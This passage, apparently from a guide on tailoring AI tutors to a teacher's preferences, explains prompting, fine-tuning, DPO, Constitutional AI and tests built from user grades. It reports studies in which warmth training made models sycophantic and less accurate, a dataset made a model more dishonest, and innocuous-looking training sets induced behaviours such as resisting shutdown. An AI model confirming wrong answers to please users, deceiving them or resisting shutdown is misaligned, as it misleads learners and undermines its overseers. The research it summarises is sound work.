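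The model has to read such a prompt again in every conversation. In the study, prompting used 38 times as many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) as fine-tuning when the models were answering. Most of the cost of fine-tuning comes at the start, and the computing for a small project can be cheap. In *From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning a model with 14 billion weights using LoRA took 28 to 42 minutes on one specialised chip. LoRA trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. Collecting the feedback and checking the result will probably cost the teacher and her developer more than the training run.

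Prompting suits rules that the teacher can state and expects to revise. Fine-tuning makes more sense for qualities she can recognise but not describe, or for a tutor with so many pupils that a long prompt becomes expensive. Participants in PRISM-X also preferred the fine-tuned models to the prompted ones. But fine-tuning is harder to undo and tends to have larger side effects, so the developer should first try the teacher's rule as a prompt on a batch of pupil messages, and train only if the tutor keeps breaking it.

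### Sliders that steer a model as it writes

A user may feel that a draft is wrong without knowing what to ask for. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gives such a user sliders to try for different aspects of style. The sliders change the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text, and leave its weights fixed.

To find sliders, the system has the model write 30 versions of the requested text and records the average activations for each. It then uses principal component analysis to find up to three directions in which the activations vary most. A second language model compares versions from the two ends of each direction and names the direction. For an urgent message asking colleagues to help fix a crash, the names were Urgency, Formality and Directness.

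When the user moves the sliders, the system rewrites the draft and changes the activations at every step:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ (α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂ + …)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer of the model, and ‖*h*‖ is its length as a vector. Each *v* is a direction of length 1, and each α is a slider position between −1.5 and 1.5. Setting one slider to 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the original activations. At zero the system adds nothing, so the user can return to the first draft. If no slider fits, she can type in a quality, and the system builds a direction from the difference between text with that quality and text without it.

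Sixteen people revised the same five drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. They took an average of 3.2 minutes per draft with the sliders and 5.7 minutes by typing, even though they had to wait about 15 seconds each time they changed a slider. Their median ratings of mental demand and frustration were both 2 on a seven-point scale with the sliders, compared with 5 when typing. They rated their success at 6 with both methods. All of them had written prompts before and 13 used AI for writing every day, so the sliders saved effort even for people who already had experience with prompts.

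Every participant said that the sliders offered changes they wanted, and 15 of 16 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for them. One, who wanted a storm scene to feel more uncomfortable, said of the Dissonance slider, "I couldn't think of how to describe it". These answers fit the researchers' view that people recognised preferences they couldn't put into words. But people might equally have got the preferences from the slider labels, as they might from a dialogue system that proposes reasons.

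The sliders sometimes changed more than their labels described. Participants gave a median rating of 4.5, close to the neutral midpoint, when asked whether the sliders changed only what the labels described. Thirteen participants used a display that highlighted what had changed. Nine participants said the sliders gave them more control and seven chose the other interface, but they split eight to eight on which they would use for their own writing. The researchers had told them to rely on the sliders, though the full system also accepts typed instructions, and several asked for a mixture of the two. No independent readers judged the finished texts.

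DimSteer finds its controls separately for each request, so a slider that works for one pupil's message may be missing for the next. The teacher would get a "hint or answer" slider only if the 30 versions differed in that way. Sliders therefore look more useful for adjusting the tone of a letter to parents than for setting a rule that the tutor must always follow.

### Scoring replies against the user's own words

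A developer can also build a reward model without changing the tutor, by giving a language model the teacher's rule or a record of her answers. Blair and colleagues' system for learning what people mean by "respectful" does this. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt containing a principle, three solved examples and two replies to a user, in random order. The model estimates the probability that each reply fits the principle better, and the reply with the higher probability is chosen.

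The tutor could write several replies to each pupil and send only the highest-scoring one. This leaves its weights unchanged, and if the teacher rewords her rule, the new wording applies from the next message. But every message takes several times as much computing. Fine-tuning the tutor on the scores avoids that extra computing, though any change to the rule requires another training run.

Either way, errors in the scores carry over to the tutor, so the developer should first compare the scorer's choices with the teacher's on held-out pairs.

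### Direct preference optimisation

DPO trains the language model on preference pairs by minimising this quantity, called the loss:

*L* = −E[log σ(β log(π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*)) − β log(π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*)))]

- *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ is the reply the person preferred and *y*₂ is the reply she rejected.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training would write reply *y* to prompt *x*.
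- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the model as it was before training.
- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of π/π₀ is called a log-ratio, and it is positive if training has made the reply more probable and negative if less.
- β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.
- σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
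- E is the average over all the pairs, and the minus sign makes a lower loss better.

Suppose a pupil asks for help with 2/3 + 1/4. The teacher prefers a reply that asks which number both 3 and 4 divide into and rejects one that gives 11/12. Before training, both log-ratios are 0, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss for this pair is 0.693. After some training, the log-ratio is 2 for the hint and −1 for the answer. The hint is now about 7.4 times as probable as it was, and the answer is about 0.37 times as probable. With β at 0.1, the calculation is:

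margin = 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.3

σ(0.3) = 0.574

loss = −log 0.574 = 0.554

This is the usual formula for a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. The model in training therefore acts as its own reward model, and it assigns a 57.4% probability to the teacher preferring the hint. As this probability rises towards 1, the pair has less effect on the weights.

β determines how far the model can drift, because a smaller β means the model's behaviour must change more to fit the same choice. A probability of 88% requires a margin of 2, so the two log-ratios must differ by 20 when β is 0.1, but only by 2 when β is 1.

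The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 and −4 also give a margin of 0.3 and a loss of 0.554, although the teacher's preferred hint is now less probable than before training. The probability that both hints lost must have gone to other replies, which she may never have seen. The loss can therefore fall without the tutor writing more of what she liked, so the developer has to read some new replies to check.

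If the replies the teacher prefers are usually shorter, the model may just learn to be brief. She and the developer can reduce this risk by including pairs in which the hint is the longer reply, or in which both replies are hints and only one is sound.

### Personalised fine-tuning with P-DPO

Standard DPO treats every pair as if the same person had made all the choices. If half the teachers in a school want hints and the other half want worked solutions, their choices train the same model toward conflicting behavior. Kirk and colleagues used an extension called P-DPO, which also accounts for who made each choice.

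P-DPO gives every user an embedding, a block of numbers that the model receives before the prompt as though it were ten extra tokens. Training adjusts these numbers until they help the model predict that user's choices, so they can capture tastes that she has never put into words. But she can't read the numbers to find out what the model has learned about her.

Most users supply too few choices to learn a whole embedding from scratch. P-DPO therefore builds each one from shared components:

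*e*ᵤ = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*V*ₖ

All users share the components *V*, and only the weights *w* are specific to user *u*. The system therefore uses a new teacher's few choices only to work out how to mix patterns it has already found in other people's choices. Training sets the components, the user weights and the language model's own weights together.

The loss for each pair has two parts:

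*L*(P-DPO) = α *L*(*u*) + (1 − α) *L*(*u*₀)

*L*(*u*) is the DPO loss when the model in training receives the user's own embedding. *L*(*u*₀) is the loss for the same pair when the model receives a generic embedding that all users share. The developer chooses α, between 0 and 1, to balance the two losses. For example, if the teacher's pair has a loss of 0.554 with her embedding and 0.693 with the generic one, and α is 0.5, the combined loss is about 0.624. Training with the generic embedding teaches the model what people tend to have in common, so the model can start with that embedding for someone who has given no feedback.

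Kirk and colleagues trained the system on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. They also trained a standard DPO model on everyone's pooled choices, without recording who made them. The pooled model can still adapt a little to individuals, because people with different tastes often ask about different things. In blind tests with the original participants, the personalised system did only slightly better than the pooled model.

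Removing one person's influence from a personalised model is hard. Deleting the teacher's weights *w* returns her to the generic setting, but her choices also helped shape the shared components and the language model. The developer can remove those effects only by retraining without her data.

### The steps of Constitutional AI

A developer can also train on the teacher's written principles, with language models making the comparisons. The best-known procedure comes from Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, who used it at Anthropic to make a model less harmful. They began with a model that human feedback had already trained to be helpful. Applied to the tutor, the steps would be as follows:

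1. The developer collects messages that tend to provoke bad replies, such as a pupil demanding the answer to 2/3 + 1/4.
2. The model replies, "It's 11/12."
3. The developer draws a principle at random and asks the model to criticise its reply by that standard. It notes that it has done the pupil's work.
4. The model rewrites the reply as a hint. The third and fourth steps can then repeat with other principles.
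5. The developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the final versions.
6. The resulting model writes two replies to each message, and a language model picks the one that better fits a principle.
7. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it to fine-tune the model further by reinforcement learning.

The fifth step gives the model a good starting point, and the last two bring most of the improvement. Bai and colleagues also found that asking for a criticism before the rewrite made replies less harmful than asking for a rewrite straight away.

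About ten principles replaced the tens of thousands of human judgements about harm that developers usually collect. The reward model still learned helpfulness from human comparisons. When developers change a principle, they can generate new comparisons without hiring anyone. Outsiders can also read all the principles, which would be impractical with tens of thousands of ratings.

Crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to earlier ones trained on human judgements of harm. Raters had rewarded evasive replies, so the earlier models often dodged difficult questions, whereas the new one explained its objections. However, the researchers had told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which favoured the new model. The result therefore shows that the method met its designers' aim, but it is weaker evidence of what people would have chosen without that instruction.

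Bai and colleagues chose their principles in what they call a "fairly ad hoc" way and recommended that more people take part in future. A later project did this by gathering principles from the public. The general approach is still in use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the company trained that model towards the values in a published constitution and still employs people to compare replies.

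This approach appeals to a teacher because she can write ten rules herself. But the language model that compares the replies also interprets the rules, so she should decide how they apply to borderline cases, such as a reply that stops at 8/12 + 3/12, before training starts.

### Which principles match people's choices, and which ones a model follows

A principle that sounds right may have little effect in training. Kyrychenko and colleagues tested principles before and after training and found that different ones did well each time.

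One study took 185 principles from AI developers, members of the public and psychological research. Llama-3-8B, a small model, used each principle to choose between two replies in each of 1,800 conversations where people had already picked a favourite. Its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Positively worded principles, such as choosing the most reliable reply, had 27% higher odds of a match than negatively worded ones, such as choosing the least unreliable. If a negative principle matched 55% of choices, a positive one would match about 61%. Principles about actions did slightly better than principles about character. The people had never seen the principles, so the test shows which wordings lead a model to the replies people chose, not which principles they would endorse.

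The researchers then fine-tuned two models on conversations about harmful requests, one with 58 of Anthropic's principles and one with 15 of those 58. They chose the 15 by finding principles that led to the same choices and removing the redundant ones. Another copy of Llama-3-8B compared each trained model's replies with the original model's, one principle at a time.

| Principle | How often the judge preferred the model trained on all 58 |
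|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 63% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62% |
| Average of all 58 | 46% |
| Friendly response | 26% |
| Humanity first | 25% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23% |

The trained model did slightly worse on average against its own constitution than the model it started from. It improved mostly on principles about avoiding a specific behaviour and got worse on broad, positive ones. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract ideals. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because the principle with the worst result, ethical sensitivity, is also worded negatively. The training conversations all concerned harmful requests, where a cautious reply usually wins, so the model may have learned caution at the expense of friendliness.

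The 15 principles worked about as well as the full 58. The model trained on them scored 0.68 on resisting attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 0.58 for the model trained on all 58 and 0.45 for the original model. It also refused harmless requests less often than either of the other two models. The teacher therefore has little to gain from a long list, but she needs to test each rule separately, because an average score could hide that the tutor has become less kind while getting better at withholding answers.

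### When training for warmth makes a model less accurate

Suppose the teacher finds the tutor too cold and has the developer train it on friendlier replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of such training on five models, from Llama-8b to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each in a warmer style without changing its meaning or accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewrites and trained the models on the full set twice.

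The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, from original error rates of 4% to 35%. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in a summary with the same title, describes a user asking whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warmer one might describe coughing as an "interesting response".

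The gap between the warm models' error rate and the originals' grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness, 11 points when they suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 points when they suggested a wrong answer and expressed an emotion. The boy close to tears might do both by writing, "I'm useless at this. Is it 3/7?" A warm tutor would be more likely to tell him he is right.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm replies were shorter, but the gap was still 7 points after adjusting for length. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning in general did not explain the gap. One possible cause is that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, and the models learned the two habits together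 from human writing.

A developer who ran only standard tests would have missed the problem and released the warm tutor. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and, except for Llama-8b, on a broad exam. They also refused harmful requests just as often.

Asking for warmth in the system prompt had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect. With one model, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated a wrong belief. A prompt is easier to withdraw than training, but the teacher still has to test it. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement. The teacher could write some, such as "You've kept going, and that's hard. It isn't 3/7, though. Can you add thirds and quarters before you make the pieces the same size?" Nobody has yet shown that training on such examples keeps a model both warm and honest.

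### Predicting side effects before training

The side effect in the warmth study makes sense in hindsight, but often a side effect has no obvious link to the training. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning image generators on harmless pictures can weaken their safeguards against producing harmful ones. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that made the language model Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which was discovered only after release.

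The discovery influenced how Anthropic trained the next version, Opus 4.8. In a test where models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992 at the highest effort setting. The two versions differed in other ways, so the change in training may not explain the drop. Still, a model can learn a wanted skill and an unwanted habit from the same dataset, and a developer who removes that dataset may lose both.

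Ye and colleagues wanted to know whether anyone could spot such effects by reading the data. They built an automated search that found 6,575 ordinary-looking sets of about 150 requests and replies, each of which produces an unrelated behaviour in a model trained on it. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it answers criticism with repetitive apologies. Although the search used a very small model, 72% of the sets had their effect on all five of the other models tested.

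Machine-learning researchers then looked at 64 of the sets and guessed which of eight behaviours each would cause. A guess counted as correct if the set caused that behaviour at all. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time. Much of its advantage came from answering "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two thirds of the sets. When a guess counted as correct only if it named the behaviour the search had aimed for, the model was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

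The researchers searched for sets with surprising effects, so these figures don't show how often ordinary feedback has them. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when the researchers trained again. But if specialists can barely beat chance, the teacher can't be expected to approve her training data just by reading it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues try to predict the side effects of training on a dataset from the model's activations, without training the model. They run the model on the dataset, average its activations, and add this average to its activations while it answers test questions. If the answers change, training on the data may change them too. The arithmetic resembles DimSteer's, with the dataset in place of the slider. The table shows how often a model named each target as its favourite animal, leader or place. Screening had removed any visible connection with the target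 from the training data.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13% | 26% | 30% |
| The UK | 5% | 13% | 11% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9% | 22% | 98% |
| New York City | 76% | 83% | 3% |

The first two predictions were close. The third got the direction of the change right but not its size, and the fourth got the direction wrong. A keyword search and GPT-4o's reading of the data found nothing in any of the four cases. The prediction method used about a fifth of the computing time of fine-tuning.

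The researchers tried different strengths for the added activations and reported the best result. A developer who has not yet trained the model wouldn't know which strength's result to trust. The method also can't reveal a side effect that nobody thought to ask about, because it needs a question for each one. For a small tutor that takes under an hour to train, training a trial copy and comparing it with the original is simpler.

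### Checks before and after training

The teacher can do most of the following checks herself, and none of them requires her to understand the training.

**Before training**

- Try the rule as a written instruction first. If the tutor follows it on 20 unfamiliar pupil messages, there may be no need to train.
- List what must stay the same. For the tutor this could include correct arithmetic, telling pupils when they are wrong, and refusing dangerous requests.
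- Write several test messages for each item on the list, and keep them out of the training data. Ask some questions three times: plainly, with a wrong answer attached, and with a wrong answer from a pupil who sounds upset.
- Read a random sample of the training examples, especially any that a model wrote or rewrote. Look for habits they share by accident, such as always being short or always opening with praise.
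- Ask a current AI model what else the examples might teach. Add its suggestions to the test messages, but don't take a clean report as proof that the data is safe.
- Have the developer save a copy of the tutor, and agree on which results would mean going back to it.

**After training**

- Give the old and new tutors the same messages, and judge the replies without knowing which tutor wrote which.
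- Mark each rule separately. If the tutor gives better hints but confirms more wrong answers, go back to the saved copy.
- Compare the replies for length, flattery and agreement, even if nobody meant to change them.
- Hold a few whole conversations with the new tutor, since some problems appear only after several messages.
- If something has become worse, have the developer train again without the examples most likely to have caused it, and repeat the same tests.

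## Letting users set and apply the tests

After a developer retrains a teacher's AI tutor, the teacher can read 20 replies and judge whether it behaves as she intended. She can't read thousands of replies after every change, so she needs tests that a computer can run. Those tests need checking too, because a program's grades can differ from what she intended as easily as the tutor's replies can.

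### Building checks from a user's grades

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, presented EvalGen, a tool that helps users build such tests and compare them with their own judgement. Applied to the tutor, it would work like this:

1. A language model reads the tutor's instructions and proposes criteria, such as "does not state the final answer" and "stays under 80 words". The teacher edits or deletes them and adds her own.
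2. She chooses whether program code or an LLM judge should apply each criterion. Code is better at counting words, while a judge can handle a standard like "sounds encouraging".
3. A language model writes several versions of a check for each criterion. Every version either passes or fails a reply.
4. While the tool writes and runs these versions, the teacher gives a sample of replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
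5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the version that agrees best with her grades. It then shows her how well the checks agree with her, and she can drop any criterion for which no version works.

EvalGen alternates between replies that are probably good and probably bad according to its checks, so that even a small sample should contain both. When the researchers picked 16 replies at random instead, the quality of the resulting checks varied widely between trials.

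The single grade in step 4 saves time but loses information. EvalGen treats a reply with a thumbs-up as meeting every criterion, and a thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion the reply failed. Three of the nine people who tried the tool found it hard to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade one criterion at a time.

### Measuring how well a check agrees with its user

Shankar and colleagues use two measures. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that a check flags, and the false failure rate is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake. Suppose the teacher grades 100 replies and rejects 20. If a check flags 15 of those 20 and 10 of the 80 she accepted, its coverage is 75% and its false failure rate is 12.5%.

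coverage = 15 / 20 = 75%

false failure rate = 10 / 80 = 12.5%

The researchers combine the two into a score they call alignment, the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of good outputs that pass:

alignment = 2 × coverage × (1 − false failure rate) / (coverage + 1 − false failure rate)

= 2 × 0.75 × 0.875 / (0.75 + 0.875) = 0.81

A harmonic mean is low if either of its parts is low. A check that passes everything would agree with the teacher on 80 of the 100 replies, but its coverage and its alignment would both be zero.

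The alignment score doesn't measure how often a reply that fails the check is actually bad. In this example, 10 of the 25 replies that fail are good. If training improves the tutor until only four replies in 100 are bad, a check with the same coverage and false failure rate will catch three of them and wrongly fail 12 good ones. Its alignment is still 0.81, but four out of five replies it fails are now good, and the teacher may start ignoring its results. Adding checks can make this worse, because EvalGen fails a reply if any one check fails it.

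The researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that chooses criteria without asking the user. They graded the outputs themselves, giving SPADE all their grades and EvalGen only 16 per task. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, and both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, both tools caught only 33% of the bad outputs, though EvalGen needed three checks instead of five. A common fault in these summaries was that they revealed personal information. Letting a person choose the criteria reduced the number of checks on both tasks and caught more bad outputs on one.

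Studies of LLM judges often report raw agreement, the share of cases on which the judge and a person give the same verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts of between 66% and 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. That sounds high, but the useless check above reached 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The teacher's check agrees with her on 85 of 100 replies. She rejects 20% of replies and the check fails 25%, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65%. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.65) / 0.35 = 0.57, while the check that passes everything has a kappa of zero.

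In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), pairs of human raters had an average kappa of 0.80 when they scored the accuracy of answers. The paper counts a judge as human-like if its kappa is close enough to that average. A high correlation is not enough, because a judge that marks every answer one point too low correlates perfectly with the human scores without ever matching them. People would probably agree less about whether a hint is kind than about whether an answer is accurate, so 0.80 may be too strict a target for a tutor.

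### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen to nine professionals with experience building products with language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to write checks for a program that picks out well-known people and organisations mentioned in tweets. Eight were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. But when asked whether the finished checks agreed with their own grades, participants gave ratings from 1 to 6 out of 7, with a median of 4.

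The ratings were low mainly because participants were still unsure of their criteria while they graded. Grading required criteria, which they could work out only by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting change in people's standards "criteria drift".

Participants sometimes added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and sometimes changed what an existing criterion meant. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two participants first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs if most of the items were proper nouns. One of these two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade to be consistent with earlier grades, not because the output seemed bad.

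Grading can also reveal that a criterion was ambiguous from the start. Participants wanted no hashtags in the results, and EvalGen wrote a check that looked for the # symbol. This suited one participant, who accepted "Nike" in place of "#Nike". Another wanted the program to ignore Nike if it appeared only in a hashtag. More grades would not have helped that participant, because every version of the check was based on the same misunderstanding.

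Criteria drift resembles preference construction, in which people form a preference while answering a question. It also happens in marking, where teachers often revise a mark scheme after seeing several pupils make the same mistake, and then re-mark the earlier work. If a user doesn't go back and revise their early grades, the tool will have early and late grades that reflect different standards, and the check that best fits all of them may fit neither standard.

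However, people can change a grade without changing their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. On the ten-point scale, one person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the change was clearly more than chance. Yet the importance that participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Much of what the title calls drift could therefore be ordinary inconsistency.

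### Whether the outputs dictate the criteria

A sceptic could object that criteria drift is just people describing whatever examples they happen to see. If the teacher reads three tidy replies with bullet points, she may decide that good replies have bullet points. Her tests would then favour the model that wrote the examples.

For *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers, and ten lay users who had received dietary advice or help with learning. Each participant wrote criteria for judging replies to three requests in their field, such as a request to give a hint to a student stuck on an algebra problem. They then read three models' replies to each request and revised or added to their criteria. Five language models did the same task.

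Before seeing any replies, the experts drew on professional knowledge that the request didn't mention. One dietitian set minimum levels of fibre and protein for a breakfast cereal. Lay users cared more about plain language and layout, and the language models mostly restated the request.

Some of the later criteria support the objection. At first, the experts wrote no criteria about visual formatting, but they added some after reading well-formatted replies. All three groups began to ask for features that the replies already had, such as worked examples and an encouraging tone.

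People also wrote criteria that the replies failed. A dietitian read a reply recommending diets she considered potentially harmful, and wrote that a good answer should exclude them. Lay users asked for calorie figures that were missing. These criteria were prompted by the replies but did more than describe them. The language models' criteria rarely went beyond description. A maths teacher wrote that the reply should stop after the first step, while a model added a criterion that favoured a breakdown of the next steps. A tutor that gave away too much could therefore pass a test that a model had written after reading its replies.

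People in this study were therefore responding both to real faults and to the particular replies they were shown. The results don't show how much each contributed, because everyone in a field read the same replies. Some of the additions may also have come from having more time to think, since no group got a second chance to write criteria without reading replies. Giving randomly chosen groups different replies, or none, would separate these effects.

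Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking different people at different stages. For the tutor, this would mean:

| Who | Before reading replies | After reading replies |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers | Set standards for good teaching | Look for errors and omissions, if they have time |
| Pupils | Not needed | Say whether hints are clear, during ordinary trials of the tutor |
| A language model | List basic requirements and help word vague criteria | Avoid, because it tends to copy what it reads |

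The researchers haven't tested this arrangement in practice or checked whether one group's criteria lead to more reliable grades than another's. One practical advantage is that if the teacher writes her standards down first, she can later see which ones changed and ask herself why.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool that starts from the outputs instead. It compares records, scores them, and then infers criteria and rules that would explain the scores. The user can edit these rules or correct individual scores. In one example, an ordinary LLM judge gave the highest severity score both to a child with no pulse and to a child who was bleeding but making eye contact. A clinician had scored the second child 2 out of 4. With Attune, the clinician could see and change the rule that had put that child in the top group.

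Eight experts in fields including healthcare, law and education tried the tool and quickly came to trust its criteria. They may have trusted them too soon, because criteria drawn from a set of records can easily miss a quality that all the records lack. For example, if no version of the tutor ever admits to being unsure, comparing their replies won't produce a criterion for admitting uncertainty.

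### Checking that a judge follows the criteria

An LLM judge can agree with a user's verdict without applying her criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the replies unchanged. A judge that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time, but the judge tested did so for only 16.8% of replies written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. It was apparently grading most replies on something other than the criterion, such as general quality.

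The teacher can try the same test on her own judge. She asks it whether each of 20 replies avoids stating the final answer, then whether each one states it. If both answers are yes for the same reply, the judge isn't following her rule.

Agreement on a standard benchmark cannot replace such a test. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) found that editing a rubric can shift a judge's preferences in a particular field while the judge's benchmark agreement stays steady.

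Changes to the judge can also look like changes in the tutor. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell the two apart, using judges that the researchers altered by switching to a smaller model or giving the same model stricter instructions. If the tutor's scores fall one week, the developer can have the judge regrade a stored set of old replies. Because those replies are the same as before, a drop in their scores means the judge has changed.

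### Test sets that grow from explained failures

Checks can only reveal failures in the cases they run on, and people find it hard to invent cases that a model will get wrong. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) presents a tool for developing a model's instructions and test cases together. The paper's example is a bank's chatbot that should answer only questions about finance.

1. The tool invents messages that the current instructions handle poorly or ambiguously. In one, a customer asks how to manage a credit score while applying for jobs, and the chatbot refuses because it takes this to be a question about employment.
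2. The user marks the refusal as wrong and explains why: questions about credit scores deserve an answer even if they mention other parts of life. The tool suggests two explanations, but the user can write another.
3. The tool writes three similar messages, and the user grades the chatbot's replies. This shows whether the explanation holds beyond the first case.
4. The tool proposes a change to the instructions, which the user can accept, edit or reject.
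5. All the graded messages join the test set, and the chatbot answers every message in the set again. An LLM judge that has seen the user's earlier grades marks the new replies, and the user corrects its mistakes.

With the last step, the teacher would no longer have to rerun old conversations by hand after each change to her rule.

In a study, 16 university students wrote instructions for filtering comments, spending up to ten minutes with this tool and up to ten with a version in which they wrote all the cases and revisions themselves. They built test sets averaging 14.2 cases with the full tool and 7.9 with the other version. They marked the model wrong at least once on 51.9% of the cases they had added with the full tool, compared with 26.7% with the other version. Each student then labelled 20 real comments that they hadn't used earlier. Filters made with the full tool matched these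 labels better, with an average F1 score of 0.69 against 0.56.

The students had all taken a course in AI or had similar experience, so other users might need more help. They also labelled the 20 comments after using the tool, so its suggestions may have influenced the labels as well as the filters, a problem the study of reflective dialogue shared.

The version without assistance lacked several features at once, so the study doesn't show which of them helped. Lee and Kahng got a better idea from a simulation that replaced the users with programs following fixed rules about which comments to allow. One round of revision raised accuracy from 40% to 50% when it included explanations and similar cases, but only to 43% without them. Explaining a failure therefore seems to help a correction apply more widely. Over eight rounds, accuracy rose quickly at first but levelled off at about 59%, so repeating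 the process doesn't fix every error.

A test set built this way is good for catching old mistakes when they return, but it isn't a reliable measure of how well the model works in everyday use. The tool looks for cases that the model gets wrong, so the failure rate on them will at first be higher than in everyday use. After several revisions aimed at these cases, the score may overstate how well the model works. For a fairer measure, the teacher needs a separate batch of pupils' messages that neither she nor the developer uses for revision.

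### Audits led by users

Users can also test systems they had no part in building. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon et al., 2022) proposed that people without technical training should lead audits of whole systems, because experts test only for the problems they think of. The paper's tool, IndieLabel, let ordinary people audit Perspective API, a widely used program that rates how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), these users found the problems experts already knew about and some biases nobody had flagged.

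*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to generative AI with a system that helps users notice possible harms and describe them in a form that developers can act on. However, users outside the company can't make the developer fix the problems an audit finds.

### When experts have no time to grade

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how expert judgement can play a shrinking part in a project even when everyone values it. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks in 2025 on a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The team had three developers and could call on the university's teaching consultants.

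The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but this might have damaged the lecturers' trust. Instead, 18 experts typed advice to a chatbot that played a lecturer with a problem, which produced just over 130 conversations. The developers considered this too few for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on the experts'. They had no time to check the synthetic conversations before training on them.

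The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two experts, to set criteria. The experts made the draft criteria more specific and spotted cases where an LLM judge's scores differed from their own. But they couldn't see how changing a criterion affected the scores, so they made mostly small edits. Several also lost track of whether they were supposed to assess the chatbot or the criteria.

The team then asked experts to grade the chatbot's replies. For each reply, the experts had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, give a score and justify it. This proved too tedious, so the developers took over the grading, believing the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. They also adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the grades that experts and developers had given by hand. The LLM judge's scores could still change when someone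 added an unrelated line to the prompt. A judge tuned this way may reproduce the developers' idea of good teaching advice instead of the experts'.

The developers also paid less attention to criteria on which most scores were perfect, because those criteria didn't help them choose between models. That makes sense for a comparison but is risky for a test they will reuse. If every version of the tutor so far has told pupils the truth, an honesty criterion won't distinguish between them, but it could catch a later version that was trained to sound warmer and started confirming wrong answers.

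This was one team at one university, and others may manage better. The problem was partly the size of the task. Experts might have kept going longer if they only had to give a pass or fail on a single criterion, and several of the people who tried EvalGen had asked to grade that way. The consultants also suggested that they see the criteria before the workshop and test their edits live.

### How many replies to grade, and when to fix the criteria

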